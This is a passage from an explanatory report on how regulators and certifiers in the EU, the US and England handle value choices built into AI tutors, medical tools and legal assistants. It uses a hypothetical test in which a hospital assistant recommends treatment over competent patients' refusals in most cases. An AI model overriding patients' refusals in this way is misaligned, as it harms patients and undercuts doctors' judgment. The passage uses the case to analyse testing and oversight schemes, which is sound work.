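| It does not present settled facts as disputed | 198 of 200 answers passed (99%) |
| It tells different students about the same views | In 400 paired prompts, the gap between two groups was 1 percentage point (95% interval: −2 to 4) |
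| A tutor that does these three things is fair | None |

*Ethical Assurance* (2021) recommends judging how much each piece of evidence supports the claim and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. A critic could say that 40 questions are too few or that the two teachers share an outlook, and the company could answer by adding more questions and teachers. But no further test would answer a critic who rejects the last step, because that step is a value premise.

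Suppose the tutor's account of the Industrial Revolution is accurate, begins with progress, and gives progress 60% of the words and hardship 40%. Whether it passes an assessment depends on how the assessor assumes progress and hardship should be presented.

| What fairness requires | Result |
|---|---|
| Naming every serious view | Pass |
| Giving serious views equal space | Fail |
| Beginning with the people who bore the costs | Fail |

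If the company surveyed parents and found that 70% prefer naming every serious view, that would show the premise is popular, but the other 30% might still be right. A vote by the school board would help more if the board has the authority to decide what its schools teach. The company should then claim only that the tutor is fair as the board defines fairness. *E-LENS* (2025), another method for ethical assurance cases, similarly limits the claim to meeting "defined ethical requirements". Parents who reject the board's definition can take their objection to the board without needing to dispute the tests.

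### Which tools the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these examinations compulsory, mainly for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, includes education and the administration of justice. Medical AI usually falls under a separate rule for regulated products, which makes a system high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside body to assess that device.

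Before selling the system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and changed the dates from which the high-risk duties apply.

| Tool | High-risk? | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm that sets exam grades | Yes, by use | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
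| Tool that helps judges interpret and apply the law | Yes, by use | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic tool that device law sends to an outside body | Yes, as a product | Usually the outside body | 2 August 2028 |
| Tutor that has no effect on grades | Probably not | Nobody | |

Among AI systems classed as high-risk because of their use, only biometric ones, such as emotion recognition, can currently require assessment by an outside body. The maker of a grading algorithm therefore checks its own work, declares that the algorithm complies, and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. A teacher who sees the mark may assume that a regulator has tested the algorithm.

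A listed tool may be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The maker decides whether the exemption applies and must document the reasons, but a tool that profiles people never qualifies.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a learning assistant as high-risk if teachers use its reports to help decide grades. A language app that students choose to use and that leads to no certificate is not high-risk, nor is a learning companion for students with dyslexia or autism if it plays no part in grading. By this reasoning, a tutor that gives every pupil in a country the same slanted account of a war would probably not be subject to the high-risk duties, although a tutor that helps to mark their spelling tests would be. This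 is because the Act's high-risk rules for education are meant to cover decisions about a person's education and career, and a slanted lesson does not decide anything about a particular pupil.

### What the duties require on values

The amended AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to examine their data and record their assumptions about what the data measure (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If this duty had applied to the American care-management algorithm, its maker would have had to record that it used predicted cost as a proxy for medical need. An assessor could then have questioned that assumption before any hospital used the tool. The Act does not determine which target the maker should have chosen.

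The duty to look for bias covers only biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of "bias". It would clearly cover a grading tool that marked essays by Roma pupils more harshly, but it might not cover one that preferred essays describing the Industrial Revolution as progress.

The Digital Omnibus lets makers process sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, under strict conditions if other data would not be enough to find a bias. It extends this permission to makers and users of systems that are not high-risk, but does not require them to look for bias. A paired-prompt audit can do without sensitive data because it uses invented students, but a study of whether real pupils from one ethnic group learn less from an AI tutor probably needs it.

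Makers must also reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", and test the system against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. The article does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so the maker of a tool that detects disease would have to choose the decision threshold. For most education and justice tools, no outside assessor has to review such a choice before the product goes on sale.

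The Act's rules on human oversight require makers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. Like a warning that the tool makes mistakes, these rules help when the output is wrong but may do little when the system recommends one of two defensible options. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. They do not have to state how it tends to resolve conflicts between values, so a value label would go beyond what the Act explicitly requires.

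### Late standards and impact assessments

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a maker who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI about preparing for the standards, which were still drafts in March 2025. In July 2026 the European Union cited the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026.

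The guidelines on which systems are high-risk are also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft on 19 May. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

The duties will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new dates. Makers and users of systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private school could therefore keep using an older grading tool indefinitely, as long as its maker doesn't significantly change the design.

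The Act also requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use most systems that are high-risk because of their use. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do and what they will do if that harm occurs. A school that uses an AI tool to place pupils in advanced classes would have to consider its own pupils, which the tool's maker cannot do in advance. The Digital Omnibus lets the school reuse parts of its data-protection assessment and directs the EU's AI Office to develop a questionnaire for the fundamental-rights assessment. The questionnaire will save schools work, but it may also encourage them to answer without much thought. A school could complete it conscientiously and still not settle whether places should go to the pupils with the highest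 marks or to those who would gain most.

### Whether certification lends authority to a disputed choice

The main criticism of this system is that it can make a disputed choice look like an official finding. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that before the AI Act, the EU had never used the CE mark to attest compliance with fundamental rights. A toaster standard can set a maximum handle temperature, and few people dispute the judgment it involves about how many burns are acceptable. Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers precise standards for discrimination and other nonphysical harms difficult to write in practice.

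Critics also object to who makes the choice. *Standardised bias?* notes that standards bodies are left to work out much of the technical detail of the duty to look for bias. In research by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, most experts saw prohibitive barriers to civil society groups taking part in setting standards, including the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry. Germany's Weizenbaum Institute argues that relying so heavily on private bodies weakens democratic oversight. A committee made up largely of company experts could decide what counts as an acceptable difference between groups of pupils, and schools might then take the CE mark as proof that a grading tool is fair.

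Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that standards require "ethical disclosure by default" instead of answering such questions. A standard would specify the minimum tests, records and public reports, and leave the value choice to local people with the legitimacy to make it. For example, the maker of a grading tool would have to publish the tool's error rates for each group, and the school board would decide whether they were acceptable. A certificate would confirm that the report was complete, without approving the tool's values.

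This seems the best answer to the criticism, although it does not remove every value choice from the standard. Somebody still has to decide which groups to report on and which errors to count, as the interview and hiring ratios showed. This approach also gives school boards work that many lack the time and expertise to do. A board that does not understand the report will probably accept the maker's settings, and with them the maker's value choice.

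Certification can also clarify who is responsible. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to put their name and contact address on the product or its documents, and to set out which managers and staff are responsible for what. In the nH Predict lawsuit, by contrast, the two sides are still arguing over whether physicians or the software determined patients' coverage. Even when a parent objects to a grading tool because of its values, it helps her to have a named contact, especially one who can change the product, as Lam and colleagues require in their audits.

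## Approval and certification of medical AI

Medical AI gets more outside scrutiny than AI tutors or legal assistants, because makers of many medical devices need a regulator's permission to sell them. In the United States that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, according to MedTech Dive. FDA reviewers look closely at whether a device works, but they consider its built-in values mainly when those values affect error rates.

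### An eye-disease tool at the FDA

Suppose a company has built software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, which can lead to blindness.

The company first states the tool's intended use: what it detects, in which patients, and who will use it. It might say that the tool helps family doctors find adults with diabetes who need to see an eye specialist. The FDA checks whether the evidence supports this claim, but it normally accepts the value choice behind the intended use. For example, it does not normally ask whether the company should have aimed to detect milder damage, which would get some people treated earlier but worry others who would never have lost their sight.

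Most moderate-risk devices reach the market because the maker shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, with the same intended use and at least as safe and effective. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, the earlier device misses 10 cases and raises 90 false alarms, while the new tool misses 13 and raises 54. The new tool avoids 12 false alarms for each extra case it misses, so whether it is as good depends on whether one missed case is worse than 12 false alarms. Reviewers examine such figures and can reject the tool, but they do not have to ask whether the earlier device had the right balance between missed cases and false alarms.

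If no earlier device is similar enough, or if the risk is high, reviewers weigh the tool's benefits against its risks more directly. FDA guidance lets them consider how much risk patients would accept. This weighing is the closest the FDA comes to openly examining a value choice.

To count errors, the company needs a reference standard, a set of answers that it treats as correct. It might ask three specialists to read each photograph and take the majority's view. As with the slides of rat livers, a vote hides disagreement about borderline cases, and the same tool would have different error rates if the specialists were stricter. The FDA examines who the specialists were and how they worked, but largely assumes that they drew the line between diseased and healthy eyes in the right place. In January 2026 the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard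 Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026), so companies now have less general advice on gathering such evidence.

A medical AI tool's labelling gives its intended use, directions and warnings, and usually its test results. A doctor may learn from it that the tool misses 13% of cases, but the labelling rules don't require the company to explain why it accepted more missed cases in return for fewer false alarms.

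Finally, if the company wants to update the tool, it can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the expected changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The first such plans emerged in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For the eye tool, a plan could set limits on both kinds of error, so that the FDA could examine the balance between them before any update. Such plans work less well for a tool that gives advice. An update can change which option the tool recommends in a dilemma, as happened with GPT-5.2's successor, and tests of accuracy alone would miss that change.

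### Decision support that the FDA does not review

Much of the software that advises doctors never goes through these steps. Under a law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace or the readings of a continuous glucose monitor.
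2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Under the third condition, the software may offer options but may not direct the doctor's judgment. The FDA accepts a list of treatments in order of priority as meeting this condition. Software that ranked cancer treatments by expected survival could therefore avoid review, even though such a ranking prioritizes length of life over comfort.

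Before January 2026, the FDA regulated software as a device if it gave only one recommendation, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Under the revised guidance, such software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The agency gives examples of tools that qualify and similar tools that it will continue to regulate.

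| Tool for doctors that the FDA does not intend to regulate | Similar tool that it will regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, using the diagnosis, age and patient preferences, among other things | Also analyses brain scans |
| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgical specialist | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
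| Estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant, to support shared decision-making | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

The columns differ in the type of data and the urgency of the decision, but not in whether doctors or patients disagree about the recommendation.

Arnold & Porter point out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Taken literally, the phrase would keep many contested recommendations under regulation. If informed doctors disagree about whether to place a feeding tube, more than one option is appropriate, and software that recommends only one should not benefit from the new policy. But the company is the first to judge whether its product qualifies, and a company that has not noticed a value choice will probably think only one option is appropriate. The FDA's own back-pain example is open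 to this objection, because two patients with the same symptoms may reasonably disagree about whether possible relief is worth the risks of surgery.

Two of the examples mention the patient's values, using the terms "patient preferences" and "shared decision-making". But these examples describe what particular tools do, and the FDA does not require other tools to do the same. Basu's tests also showed that a recorded preference may have little influence.

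Tools built on language models can also qualify for the exemption. An FDA official said at a public meeting in March, recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that such a tool may meet the fourth condition if a doctor can review the basis for its recommendations. The agency suggests that makers describe the tool's data, general method and test results, and warn the doctor when patient information is missing. This would help a doctor find a weak study behind a recommendation, but checking the studies would not necessarily show her how the tool weighs a patient's refusal of treatment against a longer life.

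The FDA treats software that advises on urgent decisions more strictly, because a doctor with too little time to check a recommendation is likely to follow it. An assistant that advises on an immediate involuntary psychiatric hold might therefore need FDA review, while one that advises on long-term treatment might not.

### Patients and chatbots

The exemption covers only advice to professionals. According to the FDA, software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device. Yet MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots, which many people ask about their health, are currently outside the agency's purview. The main reason is intended use. An app sold for adjusting insulin doses has a medical purpose, but a company that sells a chatbot for general use can say that its product does not.

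Products for "general wellness" are also outside device regulation. In July 2025 the FDA warned the company WHOOP that a feature estimating blood pressure from a wristband was a medical device. According to Arnold & Porter, six months later the agency revised its wellness guidance and listed a very similar product as an example of one it would not regulate. The glucose-sensor company Dexcom added AI-written wellness advice to a product in 2024 and said it did not need to submit the feature for review.

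The FDA is also letting some companies collect evidence from patients before authorisation. Limbic, a participant in the agency's pilot programme, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice. Value choices could matter a great deal in such a product, because a therapist has to judge when to challenge a patient and when to respect her reluctance.

In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. But Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, says in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the FDA cleared a language-model function from the company UpDoc in December 2025. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. Perhaps the spokesperson did not count it because the protocol, not the language model, determines the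 treatment.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should evaluate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper is neither guidance nor a change in policy, according to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington thinks a formal policy could take months or years, and notes that the paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices.

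The FDA would rate a function's risk on two scales: how far it directs or takes action, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. Riskier functions would need more evidence. The agency would then assess the finished product somewhat like a new doctor, with standard tests followed by checks in more realistic settings. The tests would repeat questions and vary their wording, as audits of value choices also need to do.

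Innolitics list ten areas for testing, and several touch on values:

- Communication, including whether the device uses coercive language.
- Uncertainty, where false confidence about contested information would count as a safety failure.
- Staying within the device's purpose, where refusing too much would count as a failure as well as answering too much.
- Recognising emergencies, where sending everyone to the emergency department would count as harm.

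These are better than a test of medical knowledge alone. The item on contested information could cover the feeding-tube dilemma if testers apply it to disputes over values as well as evidence. But somebody would still have to decide how many needless trips to hospital are as bad as one missed emergency. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, makes the related criticism that the paper does not discuss how makers should develop the requirements their pass marks depend on.

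When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the AI's answer with that of a panel of clinicians who agree on the standard of care, or of "a median clinician in practice". Neither works well for a case like the feeding tube, where the panel would have no consensus and the median clinician would belong to a narrow majority. If the FDA also reported how clinicians were split, buyers could at least tell whether a question is settled.

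The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which has campaigned for this exchange, argues that monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict. Monitoring could also catch a change in a tool's values if the clinicians who review a sample of its answers are looking for one, but patients would bear the harm until the clinicians found it.

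### The federal label for AI in health records

A second set of federal rules covered disclosure rather than permission to sell. The HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023, required certified health-record software to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool it included. These facts made up the tool's "model card".

According to Healthcare Dive, companies had to explain how the tool should be used, how they maintained and updated it, and what its known risks and inappropriate uses were. They also had to disclose whether it used characteristics such as race as inputs, and describe how they had tried to make its output fair. These disclosures were the closest the list came to a value trade-off. A doctor could have learned from them that a kidney equation included race, and perhaps why. The list also required a description of the "value" the tool produced, but this meant its output, such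 as a risk score. Companies did not have to say which value the tool would favour when two conflicted.

At the end of 2025, the federal office for health technology (ASTP/ONC) proposed a rule, HTI-5, to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others. The office's summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, says that one revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements. According to Reed Smith, the office argued that nobody had shown the cards were clinically useful, and that removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Nonalgorithmic reported that the change became final in October 2026.

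The argument about usefulness has some merit in the case of busy doctors, but hospitals could use the cards when choosing software. The requirement had been in force for less than two years, little time to find out whether it improved their choices. Companies may still publish the information voluntarily.

### Voluntary schemes in US hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies, published non-binding guidance on the responsible use of AI on 17 September 2025. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, list its main topics as governance, privacy and transparency, data security, safety event reporting, and risk and bias assessment. According to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*, the guidance also recommends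 local validation, in which a hospital tests a tool on its own patients.

The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this guidance in June 2026, as Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reports. Coronis Health describe its five areas:

- governance
- data management
- reducing risk and bias
- monitoring safety and performance
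- transparency, education and training

None of the five is specifically about conflicts between values. A hospital could discuss such conflicts under governance, for instance by having its ethics committee review an assistant before doctors use it. But the certificate applies to the hospital, and Hooper Lundy & Bookman point out that the programme does not evaluate individual AI products or judge which uses are appropriate. Like the certificate for an AI tutoring company's management, it shows that somebody is in charge of the risks but does not show which choices they made.

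Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) in New Jersey was the first health system to earn the certification. It tells patients that they can ask their care team how AI may support their care, which gives them a chance to raise their own preferences. However, the care team can tell them how a tool weighs those preferences only if the hospital has tested this or the developer has disclosed it.

The Coalition's model card is a form in which developers describe a product's intended use, data, risks and test results. In the space for known biases and ethical considerations, a developer could write that its tool tends to favour treatment over a patient's refusal, or could write only about uneven performance between ethnic groups. Unlike the proposed "Values In the Model" label, which would set out particular value conflicts for the developer to test, the form does not specify any.

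### Britain and the European Union

Britain's medical regulator, the MHRA, opened its AI Airlock in 2024 to examine difficult products with their makers and the health service before settling on rules for them. Taking part does not mean a product is approved. The first products included a tool that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports and one that answers doctors' questions using clinical guidelines. The participants worked on problems such as tools making up statements, how to explain a tool's output, and how to monitor tools after sale.

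None of those problems is specifically about values, but the Airlock would be a good place to study one that is. In an ordinary application, a maker sends evidence on questions the regulator has already chosen, whereas in the Airlock doctors could bring a case they disagree about and see what the tool recommends. Its weakness is that it can take only a few products at a time.

The European Union's device law is stricter than American law about software that advises doctors. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs assessment by an outside organization called a notified body, and the law has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. An assistant that does not need FDA review could therefore still need an outside assessment in Europe.

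The law also requires a device's risks to be acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient", and the maker must specify in advance how it will judge this. The notified body examines that plan. But the benefits in the plan are mostly medical, such as longer survival or earlier diagnosis. A maker could count successful treatment as a benefit without considering whether the patient wanted it.

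From August 2028, many AI devices will have to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems as well as medical device law. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed removing medical devices from the group of products to which those requirements apply directly. Supporters want to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of requirements. Critics fear that devices would lose the AI Act's specific safeguards, such as those on data and human oversight. In either case, notified bodies would still carry out their assessments under device law.

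### A test with a patient who refuses

Suppose a company builds an assistant for hospital doctors on a model that gives autonomy little weight, as GPT-5.2 did in the ValuePrism study. A tester writes 100 cases in which a doctor offers a treatment to an adult who is fully able to decide. Each case has one version in which the patient agrees and one in which she refuses, and the tester asks the assistant whether the doctor should go ahead. The assistant's answer is yes in 96 of the cases where the patient agrees and in 80 of those where she refuses. Those 80 answers are wrong in places where doctors must respect such a refusal.

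| Scheme | Would it detect the problem? |
|---|---|
| FDA device review | Only if the maker or a reviewer thought to test refusals |
| FDA exemption for decision support | No, because nobody reviews an exempt tool before sale |
| FDA's ideas for generative AI | Possibly, if the standard tests included refusals |
| HTI-1 model card, now abolished | No, unless the company volunteered the result |
| Joint Commission certification | Only if the hospital's own monitoring covered refusals |
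| Coalition for Health AI model card | Only if the developer ran the test and reported it |
| AI Airlock | Only if the participants chose to study refusals |
| EU device assessment | Only if the maker or notified body treated an overridden refusal as a risk |

The FDA's proposed test for coercive language might catch a chatbot that pressures a patient to change her mind, but it could easily miss this assistant, which politely tells the doctor to proceed.

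A regulator could add the missing test with 200 prompts and set a strict pass mark, because the law already settles the correct answer. The case of the young woman with anorexia is harder, since doctors may disagree about whether she is able to decide. Instead of setting a pass mark for that case, the regulator could require the maker to publish a value label.

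## Rules and certification for AI in schools and legal work

Schools and courts had ways of handling disputed values long before AI. School boards hold hearings on textbooks, and judges publish reasons that a higher court can reject. Newer rules for AI tools mostly cover safety, privacy and accuracy, so disputes over values still go through the older procedures, which don't always fit software.

### England's standards for AI in schools

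The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out what the government expects of AI products in English schools. The January 2026 update added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Davies (2026) writes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the changes reflect discussions with students.

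The department takes a clear position on teaching method. By default, a product for pupils should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with hints, ask the pupil to try a step, and show the whole solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also alert teachers when pupils are getting the system to do their thinking, for example by pasting text into an answer box.

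In the trial, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam, which supports the rule on answers. The rule on worked examples is harder to defend, because research has often found that beginners learn more from studying a solved problem than from struggling with an unsolved one. The department allows exceptions, such as for reviewing prior knowledge, but a pupil learning simultaneous equations for the first time probably needs a worked example more than one revising them.

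The department also takes a position on emotional support, which divided the experts in Autenrieth's study. Except in short role-plays for teaching, a product should avoid phrases such as "I think" and any name or avatar that suggests a person. It should not invite pupils to talk about their feelings, and it should stop after a time limit that only a teacher can override. If a pupil seems distressed, it should direct her to human help and, where appropriate, alert the school's safeguarding lead. These rules should make pupils less likely to depend on the tutor, but a fifteen-year-old who might have confided in it may say nothing once she learns that it can alert the school.

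The standards' section on manipulation rules out flattery, guilt, peer pressure and steering users towards paid options. It also rules out "absolute, or unjustified confidence", which is the closest the standards come to addressing contested norms. A tutor that presented one verdict on the British Empire as fact might be found to break this rule, but only if the person checking it noticed that the verdict was disputed.

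On bias, the standards mainly refer to existing equality law and the data-protection regulator's guidance. These would cover an AI tutor that refused to answer Roma pupils, but the standards contain no rule on political balance. English schools have a legal duty not to promote partisan political views, and to take reasonable steps to give pupils a balanced account when political issues come up. A school could therefore be responsible for a politically slanted tutor even though the standards do not require the company to test for slant.

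The standards are guidance, but in November 2026 the department proposed a certification scheme for school technology. Lucas's *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026) reports that the department would run the scheme itself and that ministers may make participation compulsory if too few companies join. The proposals cover AI tutors, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026), and certification would focus on safety requirements. If it covers only those, a certificate will not help a head teacher find out how an AI tutor presents the Empire.

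The department could partly fill this gap without a new rule. It is working with Oxford researchers to collect examples that illustrate the standards, and the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites imagined classroom scenarios for the collection. The collection could include two contrasting answers to a disputed historical question, which would show developers what unjustified confidence looks like.

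### American certificates and ratings

In the United States, private organisations run the main schemes. Digital Promise, a nonprofit, launched a certificate called Responsibly Designed AI in April 2025. It developed the criteria with 39 district leaders, technologists, school staff and researchers, according to its *A New Certification to Empower Informed AI Product Procurement* (2025).

The company applying for the certificate supplies the evidence. Digital Promise's *Responsibly Designed AI* lists five requirements:

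- a public privacy policy
- a public data-security policy
- records of how the company looks for bias and reduces it, with two examples of bias it found and what it changed
- labels on AI-generated content that users might mistake for human work
- a way for teachers or other users to override at least one AI decision or recommendation

The certificate expires after two years. Four products received it first.

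Asking for two real examples of bias is better than asking only for a policy, but the company decides what counts as bias. Two companies could both meet the requirement after changing their tutors' accounts of the Industrial Revolution in opposite directions. Digital Promise's *Responsibly Designed AI Certified Products* describes the certificate as a way to help educators narrow down which products to try, not as an endorsement of a product or its effectiveness.

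The EDDS Institute told the UK Parliament that certification of school technology generally relies on documents from vendors, with little independent checking of how systems behave. The public documents often lack detail too. CDT's *Opening the Book* scored more than 100 education technology companies on transparency, and they averaged 4 out of 16.

The EDSAFE AI Alliance, a coalition of education groups and companies, formed partly to find a way to certify safety, one of its founders told *Government Technology*. In July 2026 it proposed a benchmark covering 15 domains of learning and teaching, according to Arizona State University's *Future-proofing human flourishing* (2026). The benchmark has not yet been built. A newer certificate for children's products, described in IEEE's *Responsible AI for Children* (2026), is meant to turn children's "rights, needs, and values" into design decisions,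 but children disagree about values as much as adults do.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that also reviews films and games for parents, tests AI products itself. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that researchers pose as teenagers, using accounts set up for that age where possible, and often repeat a prompt to see how much the answers vary. Charities and technology companies fund the work, including some whose products it rates, but the companies cannot edit the results. Each product gets a risk level, from minimal to unacceptable, rather than an overall pass or fail. However, the researchers set thresholds for the gravest harms, and currently expect a product to detect at least 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis. By June 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessments* listed 18 products or types of product, including ChatGPT-5 and the tutor Khanmigo.

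Each rating combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. If an AI tutor gives a slanted account of a war every time a pupil asks, the harm gets the highest likelihood score, and the rating then depends on how serious the assessor thinks the harm is.

| Assessor's view of the harm | Rating for that harm |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Low risk |
| Limited | Moderate risk |
| Considerable | High risk |
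| Significant | Unacceptable risk |

People who disagree about the war will probably disagree about which row applies. Common Sense Media's other questions, such as whether a product contradicts expert consensus or plays down known atrocities, are more useful for settled matters.

Testing the product reveals problems that company documents might not. Common Sense Media (2025) assessed four AI assistants for teachers, found moderate risks and warned that such tools can become "invisible influencers" on what students learn. Education Week (2025) reported that the problems included sanitised accounts of historical events and different behaviour plans for Black students. A teacher is unlikely to notice the difference in behaviour plans because she sees one student's plan at a time.

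### Bills in the states

Legislators in 31 US states introduced 134 bills on AI in education in 2026, according to *AI in K-12 Education* (Ortiz, 2026), a brief for New Mexico's legislature. The following four bills illustrate the legislators' concerns.

| State | What the measure does |
|---|---|
| Idaho (enacted) | Requires a state framework, local policies and privacy rules, and bars AI from replacing teachers, as MultiState reports |
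| Oklahoma (bill) | Requires each district to have a written AI policy, and bars AI from being the main basis for grades, as FutureEd reports |
| Florida (bill) | Covers teaching materials, notice to parents and sworn statements from vendors, as JD Supra reports |
| Virginia (bill) | Calls for guidance on keeping AI in lessons in line with the state's curriculum standards |

Virginia's bill comes closest to regulating what an AI tutor teaches, but tutors can follow the same state standards and still teach a topic in many different ways. In the study of nine states' history standards, models that received the same extract from Alabama's standards gave different impressions of city life. A district that wants a tutor to handle the causes of the Civil War in a particular way would probably do better to specify that in its contract with the vendor.

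### Could a school board adopt a tutor like a textbook?

In about twenty US states, a state board or agency decides which textbooks to approve or recommend. Publishers submit their books, reviewers compare them with the state's standards, members of the public read them and object, and the board votes. A 2026 bill in the Utah Legislature describes a similar procedure for the state's core standards, with at least 90 days for public comment and three hearings in different regions.

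These procedures rarely produce agreement, and they miss problems. In 2015 a Texas mother publicised a caption in her son's geography textbook that described enslaved Africans as "workers" brought to American plantations. The publisher apologised and changed the caption. Reviewers had overlooked it, but once she complained, anyone with the book could find the same caption on the same page.

An AI tutor has no fixed page for reviewers to check, because its answer to the same question can vary. Suppose it gives an unacceptable answer to a question about slavery 1% of the time. If reviewers ask the question 100 times, the chance that they never see the bad answer is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After 300 attempts it is about 5%. If 50,000 pupils then ask the question once each, about 500 will get the bad answer. This calculation covers only one question, in one wording, from pupils the tutor knows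 nothing about.

A board could instead vote on the parts of a tutor that stay the same from one answer to the next: the model version, its hidden instructions, the documents it consults, and a written rule for each of the most disputed topics. It could also publish a few hundred sample answers for the public to criticise. The vendor would have to repeat the tests before each update, since a model may change several times while a school is using the same textbook.

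Parents would still need a way to complain about an answer that nobody had sampled. Under England's standards, products should record pupils' questions and the replies, so a parent could bring the actual answer to a hearing. The school would have to protect pupils' privacy, though, because every question they asked would be on file.

With these changes, adoption could work reasonably well. The board would approve a policy and check how often the tutor follows it, much as it oversees teachers without approving each lesson in advance. This would suit a dispute over whether to begin with progress or hardship. It would help less with how a tutor adapts its tone to individual pupils, which reviewers are likely to miss unless they compare many conversations.

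### A lawyer's duties

Lawyers are personally responsible for their advice, whatever tools they use. In July 2024 the American Bar Association explained in its Formal Opinion 512 how existing duties apply to generative AI. Lawyers must protect clients' confidences, check what they submit to a court, supervise their staff's use of AI, charge reasonable fees and understand a tool's limits well enough to use it competently. The opinion is advisory because each state makes its own rules, but state bodies have issued similar advice, as the Texas ethics committee did in February 2025.

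Under the opinion, a lawyer may not leave advising a client to an AI tool alone. She should also consult the client if the tool's output will influence a significant decision in the case, such as when she uses it to predict the outcome of a lawsuit.

A lawyer advising a business that could profit by breaking a contract may use a model that always recommends breach. If she passes that recommendation on, it becomes her own advice. The ABA's model rules require her to exercise independent judgment and to let the client decide the aims of the representation. They also allow her to raise moral considerations, so she can explain why some people think a promise should be kept even when damages would cover the loss.

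A lawyer may not realise that a tool's answer reflects one side of a contested question. Bar authorities have concentrated on invented citations, for which several lawyers have faced discipline, as Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports. A lawyer can find an invented case by looking it up, but she would have to ask several models the same question or vary the facts to find a default position on breach. Few lawyers have a reason to do so when the answer already looks sound.

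### What judges may delegate

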